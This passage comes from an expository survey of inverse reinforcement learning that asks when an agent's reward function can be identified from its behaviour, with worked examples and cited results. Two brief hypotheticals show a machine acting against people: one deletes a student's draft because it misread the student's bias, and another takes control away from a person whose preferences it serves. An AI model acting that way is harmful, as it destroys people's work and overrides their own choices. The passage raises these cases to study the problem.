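The second method assumes that the reward at every step combines the same few features, without specifying them. It puts the rewards for successive steps into the columns of a matrix and looks for the matrix of lowest rank, which needs the fewest features. Because this problem is hard to solve, the method instead minimises the sum of the matrix's singular values, a standard substitute that doesn't always give the lowest rank.

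In their test, the agent's interest in home and in water drifted over time. They learned a reward from its exact policy in an open grid, then predicted its behaviour in two altered grids, one with added walls and one with sticky cells. They scored predictions by log-likelihood, where scores closer to zero are better. With walls, their method scored −1.252, close to the true reward's −1.250. Copying the agent's old policy scored −1.285, better than two earlier inverse reinforcement learning methods (−1.324 and −1.355). With sticky cells, their method scored −1.244, the true reward −1.222 and the copied policy −1.302.

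The true reward in this test combined two features, so the results don't show how the method performs when that assumption is false. The features themselves are also not unique, because any reward made from "home" and "water" can also be made from their sum and their difference. Shehab and colleagues aligned the recovered features with the true ones before comparing them, but someone watching a real agent can't do this because they don't know the true features.

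### When the state records the past

A richer description of the state can make these restrictions much weaker. Suppose the state records the cat's last action as well as its room. A state-only reward can then reward an action one step late. The current room and the last action together determine which room the cat came from, so the observer can replace any reward r for an action with r/0.9 at the next step, which has the same value after discounting.

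A state-only reward on the richer states can fit the cat that stays in B 60% of the time, which no state-only reward on the two rooms could do. For example, the observer can take the logarithm of each choice probability, divide it by 0.9 and use the result as the reward on arrival. The reward for being in B is then −0.25 if the cat has just come from A and −0.57 if it has stayed. The reward for being in A is −1.02 if the cat has just come from B and −1.79 if it has stayed. The restriction still rules out only behaviour in which the cat's choices in a room depend on how it got there.

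The reward also stops being unique. From A, the cat can reach only "A after staying" or "B after switching", and from B only "B after staying" or "A after switching", so the four states form two pairs with no state in common. The observer can add 10 to the reward for "B after switching", add 1 for "A after staying" and subtract 9 for "A after switching" without changing the cat's behaviour.

Recording the time has a similar effect. Suppose day and night alternate at every step and the state records which it is. Adding 10 to every reward at night and subtracting 9 from every reward by day doesn't change what the cat does, so the observer can't tell whether the cat likes nights. If the state includes the number of steps so far, any reward that changes over time counts as a fixed function of the state. Shehab and colleagues' algorithm would then find no change of aim in any behaviour. Cao and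 colleagues' condition for uniqueness would fail too, since the agent can't reach states with different times at the same step.

A list of features prevents this only if the observer doesn't add to it. Adding "has just switched" to a list containing "being in B" and "switching" would again allow the explanation that the cat dislikes each switch but feels relief afterwards.

Even if we assume that the reward depends only on the state, we can't tell from the cat's behaviour whether it likes lamplight, because none of its actions affect the lamp. Rolland and colleagues call a variable exogenous if its next value depends only on its present one, and say that economists treat variables such as the weather and stock prices this way.

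Normalisation still gives a unique reward, because the observer sets the reward for staying to zero in every version of each room. But the observer now settles more by convention, for instance by assuming that the cat gets nothing from sitting in lamplight.

If the state records the whole history, a state-only reward can fit every policy that takes each action with positive probability. The observer again assigns the logarithm of each choice probability as a reward one step after the choice. When actions have deterministic results, the cat's choices link two histories only if they are the same up to the last action. The observer therefore can't use those choices to compare histories that diverged earlier, just as no menu could offer Maurice both versions of staying at home.

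## Does watching the agent in several environments settle its reward function?

When the owner locks the flap in room A, the three explanations of the cat's behaviour, with V(B) set to 0, 1.54 and 10, no longer make the same prediction. An observer who watches the cat before and after the change can rule out at least two of them, provided the cat's reward function stays the same. If locking the flap might also change what the cat wants, the observer can't infer anything about its old reward from how it behaves afterwards.

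### Stable tastes

The economists Stigler and Becker (1977) turned this proviso into a rule of method in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*. They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. When behaviour changes, they wanted economists to look for a change in prices or incomes, including hidden ones, because a change in tastes can explain anything. They wrote that tastes offer "endless degrees of freedom" and that economists had used them as "a convenient crutch" when an analysis got stuck.

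Stigler and Becker explain, for example, why people who hear a lot of good music usually come to want more of it, without assuming that their tastes change. They suppose that the listener values musical appreciation, which she produces from time and skill, and that listening builds skill. If an hour of her time is worth £10 and yields one unit of appreciation at first but two later, the price of a unit falls from £10 to £5. She may then go from two units a week to six, and from two hours of listening to three, with the same utility function.

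With heroin, each dose produces less euphoria as use continues, so the same euphoria takes more heroin. Someone unwilling to give up much euphoria will take more heroin and still get less euphoria. Stigler and Becker conclude that a tax would reduce an addict's use only slightly but have a larger effect on habits like music, where practice makes the activity more rewarding. An economist who said only that tastes had changed could not have made either prediction.

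### Choosing the environments

Amin and Singh distinguish two kinds of ambiguity about rewards. Representational ambiguity, which no experiment can remove, concerns the reward function's scale, the constant added to it, and the constant reward function that fits any behaviour. Experimental ambiguity remains because the observer has seen too little. Amin and Singh prove that the right experiments can remove all experimental ambiguity if the agent always takes the best action, its reward depends only on the state, and the experimenter can build any environment with those states.

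The experimenter begins by finding the best state and the worst. To compare two states, they let the agent stay in one or move to the other. One environment can contain many such pairs, so each experiment halves the number of candidates. With 100 states, seven experiments find the best state and seven more find the worst.

In each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble that sends it permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. This is the lottery method used earlier to place Bangkok between Amsterdam and Cardiff. Each choice halves the range of possible values for that state, and the experimenter can test all the states at once. Seven more experiments are therefore enough to find every reward to within 0.01, on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best.

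Amin and Singh accept that such power is unrealistic. An experimenter who can only add walls to a maze, for example, can't let the agent step from one corner to the opposite one. When the list of environments is limited, Amin and Singh suggest calculating how many reward functions each one is guaranteed to eliminate, whatever the agent does there, and choosing the one guaranteed to eliminate the most. Repeating this may take more experiments than the best possible plan, but only by a logarithmic factor.

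The approach was tested on mazes of 100 squares, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With only one maze to learn from, even the most accurate method's largest error in estimating a square's worth averaged more than 5.

### Two discount factors, or two sets of transitions

For a softmax agent, two environments can be enough. Two reward functions that fit the same policy in one environment differ by a shaping term, Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)], where Φ is a function on the states. If both also fit the agent's policy in a second environment, this difference must equal Ψ(s) − γ̃Ẽ[Ψ(s′)], where Ψ is another function on the states and γ̃ and Ẽ are the second environment's discount factor and average. Cao and colleagues call two environments value-distinguishing if the two expressions can be equal for every state and action only when Φ or Ψ is constant. The difference between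 the rewards is then constant too, so the reward function is unique up to an added constant.

The cat's house passes this test if its discount factor is 0.9 in the first environment and 0.5 in the second. Let g be Φ(B) − Φ(A) and h be Ψ(B) − Ψ(A). Staying in A and switching from B both end in A, and their shaping terms differ by g in the first environment and h in the second, so g must equal h. Staying in A and switching from A both start in A, and their shaping terms differ by 0.9g in the first environment and 0.5h in the second. Since g equals h, 0.9g must equal 0.5g, so g is zero.

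We can also calculate what the cat would do. In A, the immediate reward for switching exceeds the reward for staying by 1.39 − 0.9V(B), where V(B) is the number the observer chose when the discount factor was 0.9. B is still worth V(B) more than A at the new discount factor, because in all three reward functions a move that starts in B pays V(B) more than a move that starts in A and ends in the same room. The cat now multiplies that future gain by 0.5, so the log odds of switching are

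1.39 − 0.9V(B) + 0.5V(B) = 1.39 − 0.4V(B).

The cat still switches 80% of the time if V(B) = 0, but only 7% of the time if V(B) = 10, when the log odds are −2.61. Each possible rate corresponds to exactly one V(B), so the new rate determines V(B).

The observer must change how much the future matters to the cat, and can do this by ending visits to the house at random. If each step has a 4/9 chance of being the last, and the cat knows this, a discount factor of 0.9 becomes 0.9 × 5/9 = 0.5. This works if the cat's life after the visit doesn't depend on which room it was in. Comparing a patient cat with an impatient one is easier, but requires both to have the same reward function. Stigler and Becker would have objected to the comparison, because they held that stable preferences, applied consistently, rule out discounting the future.

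Rolland and colleagues turned the theorem into a test an observer can run on a computer. For each action, the observer writes the matrices I − γ₁T₁ and I − γ₂T₂ side by side, where T₁ and T₂ hold that action's transition probabilities in the two environments, and stacks the results for all actions. With n states, the reward function is unique up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank 2n − 1. Each column stands for a state's value in one environment, which the observer could otherwise choose freely. Each independent row removes one free choice, but one always remains because a constant can be added to the reward. The cat's matrix has four columns and rank 3, so it passes the test. For three environments, the required rank is 3n − 1.

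If only the discount factor changes, this reduces to the condition that made a state-only reward unique in a single environment. Rolland and colleagues confirmed both versions on a grid of 100 squares, where they recovered the reward function, up to a constant, by varying either the discount factor or how often the agent slipped to a random neighbouring square.

### How different is different enough?

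Passing the rank test doesn't guarantee a usable reward function. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) replaces this yes-or-no test with an angle. The shaping terms for each environment form a subspace of the space of reward functions, and the principal angles between two such subspaces measure how much they differ. The first angle is always zero because both subspaces contain the constant functions. The larger the second angle, the better a reward function learned from both environments carries over to a new one.

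For each of four changes to the cat's situation, the table gives this angle and the chance that the cat tries to leave A. We assume that the cat gets the reward for making the attempt, whether or not the flap opens.

| Change | V(B) = 0 | V(B) = 1.54 | V(B) = 10 | Second angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner locks the flap in A | 80% | 50% | 0.05% | 32° |
| The discount factor falls to 0.5 | 80% | 68% | 7% | 15° |
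| The flap opens half the time, from either side | 80% | 78% | 64% | 2.7° |
| The flap opens 99 times in 100, from either side | 80.0% | 80.0% | 79.9% | 0.03° |

All four changes pass the rank test. In the last row, however, the largest difference between the predictions is about 0.15 percentage points, and an observer would have to watch about 300,000 choices to reduce the margin of error to that size. If the observer had misjudged the flap, and it really opened every time, the second environment would be the same as the first and add no information.

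*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a trade-off in which diverse environments let the observer learn rewards that carry over widely, while strong similarity guarantees that a reward learned in one environment carries over to a nearby one. For example, an observer who wants to predict what the cat will do when the flap sticks once in 100 times can use any of the three reward functions.

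Behaviour can also conflict with the assumption of a stable reward. After the discount factor falls to 0.5, every reward function that fitted the original behaviour predicts that the cat will stay in B exactly as often as it leaves A. If it leaves A 68% of the time but stays in B 75% of the time, no single reward function on rooms and actions fits both periods. Some part of the model is then wrong, but not necessarily the assumption of a stable reward. Jacobs (2016), in *Accounting for Changing Tastes*, points out that we can only test stability and rationality together, since an unexpected sequence of choices may come from a change in preferences or from a failure to act on them.

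### Things the agent can't affect

Watching the cat in any number of environments can't show whether it likes lamplight if the lamp goes on and off by itself in all of them. The cat's actions don't affect the lamp in the original house, and they still don't if the owner locks a flap, shortens the visits or changes how often the lamp comes on.

Rolland and colleagues prove that if the state includes any exogenous variable, such as the lamp, observing any number of agents cannot determine the reward function, even up to a constant. Choices can still reveal a preference that depends on both the lamp and something the cat controls, such as liking B more when the lamp is on.

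Amin and Singh's procedure avoids the problem because their experimenter may change any transition. The experimenter could let the cat control the lamp with a switch, and the cat's use of the switch would show whether it likes the light. This wouldn't work for the weather, because nobody can give the cat control over it.

Richer descriptions contain more of these variables. Suppose the observer records whether the lamp is on, whether it is raining and whether a neighbour's radio is playing. The observer can attach a separate bonus to each of the eight combinations. Apart from an overall constant, seven numbers remain free however many houses the cat visits. If the observer also records whether it rained on each of the previous nine days, there are 4,096 combinations. These bonuses don't affect forecasts of the cat's movements, but they matter to an owner deciding whether to leave the lamp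 on for the cat's sake.

An observer can therefore predict an agent's behaviour in a new environment without identifying its reward function. Rolland and colleagues show that such a prediction is safe exactly when watching the agent in the new environment would reveal nothing more about its reward. In one test, agents crossed a grid while a randomly changing wind pushed them an extra step. The observer never identified the reward function, but after watching four agents under different wind patterns, it learned nothing more from watching others. A reward function inferred from those four gave the right policy under a new wind pattern.

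Another test used a standard model of a firm that invests while its productivity fluctuates at random. The firm's choices under two levels of volatility, 0.02 and 0.04, gave a matrix of rank 552, short of the 799 needed for uniqueness. Those choices were still enough to predict the firm's investment when volatility was 0.6. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the firm's reward was a weighted sum of its output, its remaining capital and its investment, its choices determined all three weights.

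### When the state names the environment

The observer can get round the assumption of stability altogether by writing the name of the environment into the state. "In room A" becomes "in room A on a long visit" or "in room A on a short visit". The reward function never changes, but it can now give different rewards on the two kinds of visit. For every environment e, with its own policy πₑ, the observer can choose any values Vₑ and set

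r(e, s, a) = λ log πₑ(a | s) + Vₑ(s) − γₑEₑ[Vₑ(s′)].

This applies the formula for a single environment to each environment separately. It fits any collection of policies that give every action a nonzero probability, because the cat never moves from a long visit to a short one, and the rewards on long visits don't constrain the rewards on short ones. The cat that leaves A 68% of the time and stays in B 75% of the time on short visits now has a stable reward function. With all the values set to zero, its reward for leaving A is log 0.8 = −0.22 on a long visit and log 0.68 = −0.39 on a short one.

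The label is an exogenous variable that never changes, and it makes the cat's reward function harder to identify than the lamp does. The lamp goes on and off within each house, so the observer can see whether it alters the cat's choices between rooms. But the label has only one value in each environment, so any difference between the cat's choices in two environments may come from a preference about the label.

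Jacobs objects to Stigler and Becker that stable preferences can also explain any sequence of choices if they are complex enough. People buy ice cream in July and winter boots in January even when prices and incomes stay the same, and an economist can call this a change in taste or add the season to the utility function. If no visible circumstance has changed, the economist can suppose that a hidden one has. Jacobs cites the skills in Stigler and Becker's own theory as a prime example. He concludes that whether preferences are stable is strictly a matter of definition.

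Stigler and Becker anticipated part of this. They called their hypothesis trivial in one sense, since it only tells economists to apply standard theory as widely as possible, and said that its value had to come from the results. Their account of heroin limits how hidden skill can change and what a tax will do. Giving each environment its own label sets no such limits. An observer who has fitted the cat's long and short visits can't predict its behaviour on visits of medium length, because "medium" is a new label with no rewards attached. An observer who left the label out could make a prediction and test it.

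### Beliefs about a new environment

These theorems also assume that the agent knows how each environment works. On the morning after the owner locks the flap, the cat may push at it as often as before because it hasn't found out that the flap is locked. The observer would learn nothing about the cat's reward from those pushes.

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study how much an observer can predict when the agent's beliefs are unknown. They assume that an AI system maximises expected utility according to an internal causal model, and that the observer can see the utility it obtains. They also assume the system is "grounded", meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the environment where the observer has watched it. Different models can meet this condition and still give different predictions for other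 environments.

Their main example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments, which we can call a tablet and an injection. Its utility is 1 if the patient does well and 0 if not. In the data, 40% of patients have blood pressure in a certain range. All of these patients do well on the injection, and half of them do well on the tablet. The system will now treat patients who are all taking another drug that puts their blood pressure in that range. An observer might expect it to choose the injection.

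But the data don't show how the other 60% of patients would respond with their blood pressure in that range, and a grounded system may believe anything about them. If it believes they would all do well on the tablet and none on the injection, the injection has an expected utility of 0.4 and the tablet 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. If it believes the reverse, the figures are 1 and 0.2. The system could therefore put the injection's advantage anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, and the observer can't rule out either treatment.

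Bellot and colleagues prove that such bounds are exact for changes that fix a variable at a known value. The observer can rule out a treatment only if it is worse than the alternative even under the beliefs most favourable to it. If a share p of patients were already in the range, and each treatment had the same results as before, the lowest possible advantage of the injection would be p − (p/2 + 1 − p) = 1.5p − 1. The observer could therefore rule out the tablet if more than two-thirds of patients were already in the range. Watching a system that is grounded in several environments narrows the bounds further. But if the system learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not what, the observer can rule out nothing from its past behaviour.

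The next table shows how the bounds change when the observer relaxes the assumptions. The lowest possible advantage on this scale is −1, so a bound of −1 carries no information.

| What the observer assumes about the system | Lowest advantage of the injection | Lowest advantage of the tablet |
|---|---|---|
| Its beliefs match the data, and it values the recorded results | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Its beliefs may differ from the data by up to 0.1 in total probability | −0.55 | −0.88 |
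| It values its own measure of health, which is good in at least 90% of cases where the recorded result is good | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| It values its own measure of health, which may have nothing to do with the recorded result | −1 | −1 |

In the last row, the observer doesn't know what the system believes about the new patients or what it is trying to achieve. Even with the records of every patient the system has treated, the observer then has no evidence about which treatment it will choose for the new ones.

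## What can be inferred when the agent may be irrational?

A woman who can have cake or salad for lunch takes the cake. She may prefer cake. She may prefer salad but choose badly, perhaps because she gives in to temptation. Or she may have no preference and take the cake out of habit. Methods that assume an agent takes the best action, or is at least more likely to take better ones, consider only the first explanation.

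In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can infer without that assumption. They divide an explanation of behaviour into a reward function R and a planner p, which maps reward functions to policies and represents the agent's competence and biases. A planner–reward pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. All three explanations of the woman's lunch are compatible pairs.

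| Explanation | Reward for cake, for salad | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| She wants cake and chooses well | 1, 0 | Takes the option with the highest reward |
| She wants salad and chooses badly | 0, 1 | Takes the option with the lowest reward |
| She acts from habit | 0, 0 | Takes cake whatever the rewards are |

Watching an agent in more situations doesn't reveal whether she takes the best option or the worst. Suppose she takes cake over soup, and soup over salad. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for cake, soup and salad fit if she always takes the best option, and rewards of 0, 1 and 2 fit if she always takes the worst. The best option under a reward function R is the worst under −R in every environment, so even experiments that would reveal a competent agent's reward function can't distinguish between these two explanations.

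### Any reward function fits any policy

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the environment and the agent's whole policy, which picks one action in each state, and so can predict everything the agent will do. Even then, for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π, because p can be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives.

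The observer could still think some planners more likely than others. Suppose the woman wants either cake or salad, and has one of four planners: she takes what she wants, takes what she doesn't want, always takes cake, or always takes salad. If the four are equally likely, she takes cake half the time whichever dish she wants, so her choice is no evidence about what she wants. Now suppose the observer gives the first planner a probability of 0.7 and each of the others 0.1. She then takes cake with probability 0.8 if she wants cake and 0.2 if she wants salad. If she takes cake, an observer who started with no view about what she wants should be 80% confident that she wants cake, but only because of what the observer assumed about planners. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

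This matters to anyone who wants to act on the woman's behalf. The regret of a policy is how much less it earns, on average, than the best policy would. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved that, whatever policy a helper follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the largest regret any policy could have. Suppose the helper orders lunch for the woman, and rewards run from −1 to 1. If the helper orders cake, the regret could be 2, because cake might be worth −1 to her and salad 1. Tossing a coin between the two dishes reduces the largest possible regret to 1, and no policy can reduce it further.

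To prove the general result, let M be the largest possible regret, and let σ be a policy that has this regret under a reward function R. Under R, the gap between the best policy and σ is the gap from the best policy to the helper's plus the gap from the helper's to σ, so at least one of these is M/2 or more. If the first is, the helper's regret under R is at least M/2. If the second is, σ beats the helper's policy by at least M/2 under −R, so the helper's regret under −R is at least M/2. The woman's behaviour rules out neither R nor −R. This is a worst-case result and doesn't show that a helper is likely to do so badly.

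### Simple but degenerate explanations

Most people would reject the idea that the woman always takes what she least wants, because it seems contrived. Scientists often prefer the simplest of the explanations that fit equally well, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program in a given language that outputs a description of the thing.

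Suppose the woman has cake on most days but salad on the day before a medical check-up. Three degenerate pairs fit this policy, and any other:

- The indifferent pair gives every action a reward of 0, and its planner outputs her actual policy whatever the reward function is.
- The greedy pair uses the record function, which gives 1 to the action she takes in each state and 0 to the others. Its planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
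- The anti-greedy pair gives −1 to the action she takes and 0 to the others. Its planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

She never makes a mistake under the greedy pair, but makes the worst possible choice at every meal under the anti-greedy pair. Neither pair includes a term for temptation or her health.

These degenerate pairs are nevertheless among the simplest compatible pairs. Applying the planner to the reward function in any compatible pair produces the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each degenerate pair adds only a few lines of code to the policy.

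To make this precise, Armstrong and Mindermann define four operations on planner–reward pairs. Each of the first three extracts the policy from a pair and builds one of the degenerate pairs from it. The fourth replaces (p, R) with (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that turns any reward function into the policy p would produce for its negative. A language is c-reasonable if none of these operations increases a pair's complexity by more than c.

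To prove this, suppose the simplest pair compatible with the policy has complexity m. The operations turn this pair into each of the degenerate pairs, so in a c-reasonable language each degenerate pair has complexity at most m + c.

A similar argument applies to opposite reward functions. If (p, R) is compatible with the policy, then so is (−p, −R), because the two changes of sign cancel. Reversing the signs adds at most c to a pair's complexity, and reversing them again restores the original pair, so the complexities of the two pairs differ by at most c.

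For example, suppose the simplest pair takes 10,000 bits, c is 100, and a sensible account of the woman's tastes and weaknesses takes 12,000 bits. Each degenerate pair then takes at most 10,100 bits. The account in which she has the opposite tastes takes between 11,900 and 12,100.

A simplicity prior commonly halves an account's probability for each extra bit of complexity. Any of the degenerate pairs would then be at least 2¹⁹⁰⁰ times as likely as the sensible account. But a difference of only ten bits between the sensible account and its opposite would also make one about 1,000 times as likely as the other. The theorem allows such a difference and doesn't determine which of the two is simpler, so a simplicity prior could strongly favour either one.

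All these comparisons depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the program "0" outputs the sensible pair and every other pair needs a very long program. Such a language isn't c-reasonable for any small c, but how small c must be is a matter of judgement. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that ordinary languages meet this standard, since a short loop can find the action with the highest reward. They note that defining a reasonable language in general is a long-standing open problem.

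### Is the sensible explanation more complex?

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as any pair can be. They conjecture that a sensible pair, meaning one that agrees with human judgements about rationality, is more complex, and support this with qualitative arguments.

One argument for the conjecture is that biases are detailed. In an experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to state the strength of each effect. However, the policy also contains this information, since it specifies what a person would pay after seeing each number, and the conjecture requires the sensible pair to contain information that the policy lacks.

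Armstrong and Mindermann find this extra information in the judgements. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People disagreed about which of the Allais choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. So to pick one sensible pair, an observer must choose whose judgement to follow, and when. But this doesn't show how much information the choice requires. Picking one of 1,000 candidates, for example, takes only about ten bits.

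They also point out that people have tried for thousands of years to find a simple way of deriving someone's aims from behaviour, and have failed. They regard this as suggestive, not as proof. The conjecture is hard to settle because defining "sensible" precisely would probably already solve the problem of finding the right pair. Even if the conjecture is false, the sensible pair is only about as simple as the degenerate ones, so Occam's razor still may not select it.

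### Counting computation time

The greedy pair has a short description but wastes computation. To choose from a menu of 20 dishes, its planner looks up the reward for each dish, and the record function runs the woman's policy for each lookup, which makes 20 runs in total. A measure of complexity that included running time might seem to rule out the greedy pair.

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider two such measures. One adds the running time to the length of the programs, and the other adds only the logarithm of the running time. Neither excludes the indifferent pair, whose planner doesn't use the reward function and so runs the policy only once. Under the logarithmic measure, the greedy pair's 20 runs of the policy add only about 4.3 bits. Even this difference nearly disappears if the planner has access to the code of the reward function. It can then detect that the code only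 checks whether an action matches the policy, and run the policy once. Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch the proof for this case.

Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't help either, because the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward function and the greedy pair has a very simple planner. Requiring the two to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but a mixture could still pass, such as one that uses the indifferent pair on even dates and the greedy pair on odd ones. These arguments apply when the agent could have any degree of competence. Simplicity can be more useful if the observer assumes that the agent is competent.

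### Normative assumptions and evidence from inside the agent

People judge what others want and when others are making mistakes, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Nobody can learn these assumptions from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few of them, with enough data, will be sufficient to infer the rest.

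One possibility is to look at how the agent reaches its decisions. For example, a poker player, Alice, holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Her opponent, Bob, has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls his bet. Her call has two possible explanations. She may want the money and expect to win because of the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and expect to lose because he is so confident. The two reward functions are exact opposites, yet in both cases she acts rationally given what she believes.

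If Alice is a computer program, an observer can read its code. A program whose goal is to win money might calculate the chance of winning from the cards and call if that chance is above a half. One whose goal is to lose might estimate the chance from Bob's behaviour and call if it is below a half. But the observer must know that the variable labelled as the chance of winning represents that chance, which is harder to establish for a brain than for code with helpful variable names. Armstrong and Mindermann offer the case as an illustration and don't test the approach on a real agent.

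Normative assumptions also determine whether someone has manipulated the agent. Suppose the woman starts buying cake every day after seeing an advert. If the state description records whether she has seen the advert, it could be that the advert made her want more cake and she chooses well, or that her tastes are the same and the advert made her choose badly. Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding someone's preferences as putting her in a situation where her behaviour earns much less reward than it could by her own reward function. The advertiser has done this only on the second explanation. They add that a machine that served an irrational person's preferences as well as possible would take control away from her.

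### Models of particular biases

Researchers can assume that people make a particular kind of mistake, rather than that they choose well. Many people who would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 will take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. An agent with a constant discount factor would never switch like this, but hyperbolic discounting allows it. Suppose someone divides an amount by 1 + 0.2d, where d is the delay in days. With 30 days to go until the earlier payment, the $110 is worth 15.3 to her and the $100 is worth 14.3. After those 30 days, the $100 is worth 100 and the $110 is worth only 91.7.

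The woman might likewise plan in the morning to have salad and then take the cake when she sees it. If she knows this about herself, she may take a longer route to the salad bar to avoid the bakery. An observer who assumes that she discounts hyperbolically can take the detour as evidence that she wants the salad but expects to give in to temptation. Owain Evans and colleagues have built models that infer preferences and allow for this bias and for short-sighted planning. Others have covered attitudes to risk and false beliefs about the environment.

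Assuming the wrong bias can lead to worse conclusions than assuming none. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late because they underestimated the work. An observer who assumes hyperbolic discounting may conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and a machine acting on that conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* summarises earlier experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues, in which wrong models of bias led to large errors and more accurate models reduced them.

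### Learning the planner from known rewards

An observer who knows what someone wants in some situations can learn from her behaviour there how she plans, and use this to infer what she wants elsewhere. Shah and colleagues tested this on simulated agents that moved around small grids. Some agents planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to hyperbolic discounting, and each type also had a noisy version. The observer trained a neural network to imitate the agent's planning on 7,000 policies with known rewards, then inferred the rewards behind another 1,000.

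The researchers also tried learning the planner and the rewards together, without any known rewards. They scored each method by planning optimally for the inferred reward function and measuring what share of the maximum possible true reward the resulting plan earned. The table gives the averages over all the simulated agents.

| How the observer obtains the planner | Share of the possible reward |
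|---|---|
| Assumes that the agent is optimal | 67% |
| Assumes that the agent is noisily optimal | 80% |
| Learns it from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Starts from an optimal planner, then adjusts it while learning the rewards | 86% |
| Learns it together with the rewards, with no such starting point | 3% |

In the last row, the observer makes no assumption about the agents' competence and recovers almost nothing of what they wanted, yet this method predicted behaviour best. A planner and a reward function can both be wrong and still make good predictions together. When the researchers moved the walls, the method predicted 72% of the optimal agent's actions, compared with 62% for the method that used known rewards.

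Learning the planner introduces error because a neural network only approximates it. When the agent was optimal, an observer with an exact model of optimal planning recovered 98% of the reward, but one that learned the planner from known rewards recovered only 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, researchers would need to combine learning with what they already know about human biases.

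In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without modelling the planner. The network learns from examples where both the behaviour and the rewards are known. On Shah and colleagues' grids, this did at least as well for every type of agent as the method of learning a planner from known rewards.

They also tested it on a simulated robot arm. In one task, the demonstrations showed the arm gesturing towards the place where an object should go, without ever picking the object up. On a scale where 1 means the object reached its goal, a policy trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82, and one trained on the true rewards scored 0.90. Methods that assumed the demonstrator was doing the task well scored 0 or less. The network can even learn from someone who always reaches for the mirror image of the target,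 because the mistake still reveals where the target is. Similarly, an observer who knew that the woman always takes what she least wants could infer from her choosing cake that she wants salad.

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a suitable network, their method makes the best possible use of the observed behaviour, provided the behaviour is of the same kind in training and in use. That condition can fail if someone chooses well at work but badly at lunch. The method also needs many examples. In a harder version of the pick-and-place task, where the demonstrations circled the wrong position, it scored 0.78 with 1,280 training tasks and 10,000 labelled states per task, but only 0.02 with 80 tasks and 100 labelled states per task.

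The known rewards in both studies came from simulators. When the agents are people, somebody has to decide what they wanted in the training examples, and that decision needs a normative assumption. If the person labelling the woman's lunches believes that everyone who eats cake wants cake, the network will learn to infer that anyone eating cake wants it.

### Mistakes in welfare economics

Economists face the same problem when they ask whether a policy makes people better off, because they have to decide which choices to respect. In 2009 B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to do this without inferring a planner. They count x as better than y for someone only if she never chooses y when x is available, whatever the circumstances. Suppose the woman chooses salad over cake if she orders in the morning and cake over salad if she orders at noon, but always chooses either over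 dry bread. Their method then ranks both cake and salad above bread, but doesn't rank them against each other.

Bernheim and Rangel also allow economists to disregard a choice if there is evidence that the person misunderstood the situation. For example, Americans visiting Britain sometimes look left before stepping into the road and are hit by traffic from the right, but stepping out doesn't show that they wanted to be hit.

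This approach gives an incomplete ranking instead of a utility function, and it still needs assumptions. The economist has to assume that a salad ordered in the morning is the same outcome as one ordered at noon. If the woman takes cake out of habit at every meal, the method ranks cake above salad unless other evidence shows that those choices were mistakes.

Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin argued at about the same time that choices can reveal mistakes if the economist assumes something about what people want. Suppose someone has just seen a fair coin land heads four times, and would rather have £9 if the next toss is tails than £10 if it is heads. If she likes money and doesn't care which side comes up for its own sake, she must think that tails is more likely. The economist can then allow for this false belief when interpreting her other bets. But someone who enjoys seeing tails could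 make the same choice, so the assumption that she doesn't care which side comes up is normative.

Rawat and Rust describe a similar use of a known reward in sport. If a server's reward is 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, researchers can estimate the server's beliefs about what each choice will lead to, given some restrictions on the form of those beliefs.

### How far a slightly wrong planner can mislead

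No model of human choice will be exactly right. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies what happens when the observer assumes a different planner from the one that produced the behaviour. The observer finds a reward function that would produce the observed policy under the assumed planner. The assumed planner is robust if this reward function is always close to the true one.

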